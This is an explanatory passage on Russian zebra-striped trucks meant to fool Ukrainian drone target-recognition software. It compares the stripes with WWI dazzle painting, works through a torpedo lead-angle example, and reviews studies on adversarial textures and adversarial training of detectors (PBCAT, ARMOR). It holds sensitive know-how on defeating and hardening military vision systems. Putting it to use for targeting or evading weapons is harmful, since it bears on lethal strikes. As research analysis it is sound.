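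The purpose of the zebra patterns on Russian trucks is also inferred, mostly by Russian bloggers and outside experts. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, reports that one blogger said the patterns were meant to counter the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* describes footage published on 13 April of a Hornet-type drone with automated targeting striking trucks.

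Accounts differ on how much the software decides. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that, according to Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence innovation platform, a human authorises every strike. The Hornet's software may pick out a target in advance for the operator to confirm or adjust, and one operator can supervise several drones. Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) also says that remote operators were still flying battlefield drones in July. If that is right, the stripes can help only while the software is searching and deciding what to show the operator.

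Nobody seems to have published a comparison of losses among striped and plain trucks. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, said in June that the paint would not stop his unit from burning the trucks (UNITED24 Media, *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, 2026). He gave no figures and had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but one of the Russian bloggers also doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms. In the simulation of an army truck described earlier, random colours lowered detection by only about three percentage points, though that pattern left the wheels bare and had less contrast than black and white stripes.

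### Outside the training data

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the pictures the software learned from. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said that Russian vehicles often share the same camouflage and markings, and that networks learn these along with the vehicle's shape. A network that relies heavily on dark green paint may do badly when the paint changes.

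Training makes a network score pictures like those in its training set correctly, but barely constrains its scores for other pictures. A striped truck might therefore score lower than a plain one, or about the same, and a crew painting stripes by eye cannot predict which.

Earlier, in 2023, Russian crews laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers, and this may have worked in the same way. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top.

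Humphreys expects that Ukraine will need thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles to retrain its software, after which Russia could change the paint and restart the cycle (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory). Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers keep adapting to it.

### Dazzle painting at sea

The stripes resemble dazzle painting, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Its bold shapes made a ship's speed and heading harder to judge through a periscope, but were not meant to hide the ship. A submarine commander had to estimate both to aim a torpedo at the place the ship would reach by the time the torpedo arrived.

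A small error could spoil the shot. The torpedo has to lead the ship by an angle given by:

sin(lead angle) = (ship's speed ÷ torpedo's speed) × sin(angle on the bow)

The angle on the bow is the angle between the ship's heading and the line from the ship to the submarine. If the ship makes 10 knots, the torpedo makes 35, and the true angle on the bow is 60 degrees, the correct lead is 14 degrees. A commander who misjudges the angle on the bow as 30 degrees will lead by 8 degrees, and a torpedo fired from 1,000 metres will pass almost 100 metres from the middle of the ship, enough to miss a ship 120 metres long.

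A drone corrects its course all the way to the target, so a wrong first estimate of a truck's heading has little effect on whether it hits. The stripes protect the truck only if they prevent the drone's software from recognising it at all.

### Retraining the detector

The opponent must first notice that its software is missing trucks. Zhang and colleagues at RAND describe the time this takes as highly variable, since it depends on luck, how often people check the software's work, and statistical alerts. If the software misses 20 textured trucks a day and people rewatch a random 2% of the footage, they have a 33% chance of coming across at least one of those trucks in a day and a 94% chance in a week.

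Analysts could learn little from one miss, because Ukraine's own figures imply that its software already misses about three items in ten. They would have to see several misses and connect them with the paint. This was easy with the striped trucks because the press published photographs of them within days. An adversarial texture in army greens and browns might go unnoticed for much longer.

Developers then need pictures of the new pattern, with a box drawn around each truck. They can make many of these by editing photographs of plain trucks or painting stripes on a 3D model. The thousands of pictures Humphreys mentions therefore don't all have to come from sightings. In the experiment on nets and foliage, generated pictures recovered 44% of the performance a detector had lost, without any photographs of real camouflage.

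The last steps are to retrain the network, test it and send out the new version. RAND estimates that developing a fix takes days to weeks, updating software takes hours and retraining personnel takes weeks. Zhang and colleagues write that protecting a model against one specific attack is often trivial once the attack has been detected. Testing still matters, because a network that learns stripes too well may also react to things that resemble them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, cites a logo on a civilian vehicle and something printed on a building as examples.

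The table compares these times with how long it takes to repaint 500 trucks. Both painting times assume ten crews working ten hours a day. Each crew would take two hours to stripe a truck by hand or ten hours to cover it with 15 cm squares.

| Side | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Notice the misses | Highly variable |
| Searching | Develop a fix | Days to weeks |
| Searching | Install it | Hours |
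| Hiding | Compute a new texture | About 20 hours |
| Hiding | Stripe 500 trucks by hand | 10 days |
| Hiding | Cover 500 trucks with squares | 50 days |

Painting takes longer the more trucks there are, but the opponent can retrain one network and use it on every drone that can run it. If the opponent notices the first textured truck immediately and needs two weeks for a fix, crews fitting squares will have finished fewer than 150 trucks when the texture starts to fail. Crews can apply stripes fast enough to keep up with the retraining, but stripes may not have hidden the trucks well even before the fix.

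An army could instead paint every truck differently from the start. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of dazzle patterns, and cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend a lot of time and gain little once a new pattern appeared. That depends on whether training a detector on some patterns protects it against others.

### Training against patterns nobody has painted yet

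Adversarial training tries to provide that wider protection. While the network learns, software keeps altering the training pictures in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered versions:

θ* = arg min over θ of E_x [ max over δ of L(x + δ, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x is a training picture with its correct boxes, δ is a change within set limits, and L is the detection error.

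The best results against adversarial textures come from work on clothing rather than vehicles. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on everyday photographs altered with a small, strong patch on some of the objects and a faint disturbance of at most 4 in 255 brightness levels over the whole picture. They then tested the detectors on computer-rendered people in two adversarial textures absent from the training, AdvTexture (a repeated pattern) and AdvCaT (which imitates camouflage). They optimised both textures afresh against each detector, which is the hardest test. The scores are AP@0.5 for Faster R-CNN.

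| Training | Clean pictures | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint disturbance only | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT recovered roughly two-thirds of the lost score, and it lowered the score on unattacked real photographs by less than one point, from 96.2 to 95.4. Ten defences that filter the picture or the network's internal signals, or train a detector to spot patches, all scored 6 or less on both textures.

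The type of training picture mattered a great deal. A version trained only on patches scored 1.6 and 0.8 on the two textures, so a detector trained on patches may still fail against a fully covered vehicle. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a similar failure on simulated vehicles, where two programs that find and remove patches worked well on the noisy kind they had trained on but missed a mosaic that resembled camouflage.

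The protection also varied with the detector. The same training gave a transformer-based detector a score of 57 on AdvCaT but only 17 on AdvTexture. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO, a family of detectors that developers often choose for drones, because the method must start from a network that has already undergone adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, which is within the days to weeks that RAND gives.

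### What happens when the designer responds

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, studied this cycle using printed shirts and trousers. They filmed two people turning in front of a camera and tested two detectors, one with ordinary training and one trained on faint disturbances. The table gives the percentage of frames in which each detector missed the person.

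| Clothes optimised against | Ordinary detector | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 96 | 5 |
| Adversarially trained detector | 68 | 77 |
| Both, plus a third detector | 96 | 65 |

Adversarial training of the network made the first set of clothes almost useless, and a new optimisation restored most of the effect. One texture worked fairly well against both the original network and the retrained one, which would be useful to an army that doesn't know whether the enemy has updated its drones. But the designers had full access to the retrained network, which an army might not have.

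These tests also cast some doubt on whether PBCAT would score as well against a less restricted pattern. In simulation, the adversarially trained detector scored only 6 in AP@0.5 on a texture that could use any colours, although what appears to be the same detector scored 30 to 40 on the two textures in the PBCAT study.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied a case closer to vehicles seen from a drone. They tried to defend a YOLOv3 detector against printed patches on car roofs, using only 780 training pictures of cars from a fixed overhead camera. During training they blacked out everything except the cars and put a patch of random pixels on each car. A final stage brought back the ordinary pictures to reduce false alarms. The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car was present.

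| Training | No patch | Patch made for the original detector | Patch made for the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Full ARMOR method | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Even unoptimised random patches helped, which suggests that training on many invented stripe patterns could give some protection against new ones. Removing the background produced most of the further gain. The average score of 0.62 was above the usual threshold of 0.5, but the scores varied enough that perhaps a quarter of the cars fell below 0.5. Changes to the attack lowered the average to 0.48.

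On pictures without a patch, ARMOR lost little confidence unless the image was blurred. With motion blur, its confidence fell to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary further training. That could matter on a fast drone, though ARMOR did well on a second set of pictures, taken from a moving drone over a car park, scoring 0.90 without a patch and 0.71 against a patch designed to defeat it.

### How nets and thermal covers age

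Nets also lose some of their effect when the opponent retrains. In the earlier experiment with generated training pictures, they lost about half of it. The part of the effect that comes from removing information lasts longer. If a thermal cover makes the difference in apparent temperature between a hull and the ground behind it smaller than the camera's noise, retraining won't help the opponent find the hull.

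The opponent then needs another sensor, a different angle or a change in the weather. New sensors usually take longer to field than new software.

A vivid pattern can become a liability once the opponent has learned it. Newdick points out that someone could train a drone to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Such a drone might find a striped truck more easily than a plain green one, and the crew would have to repaint the truck to regain the protection it had before.
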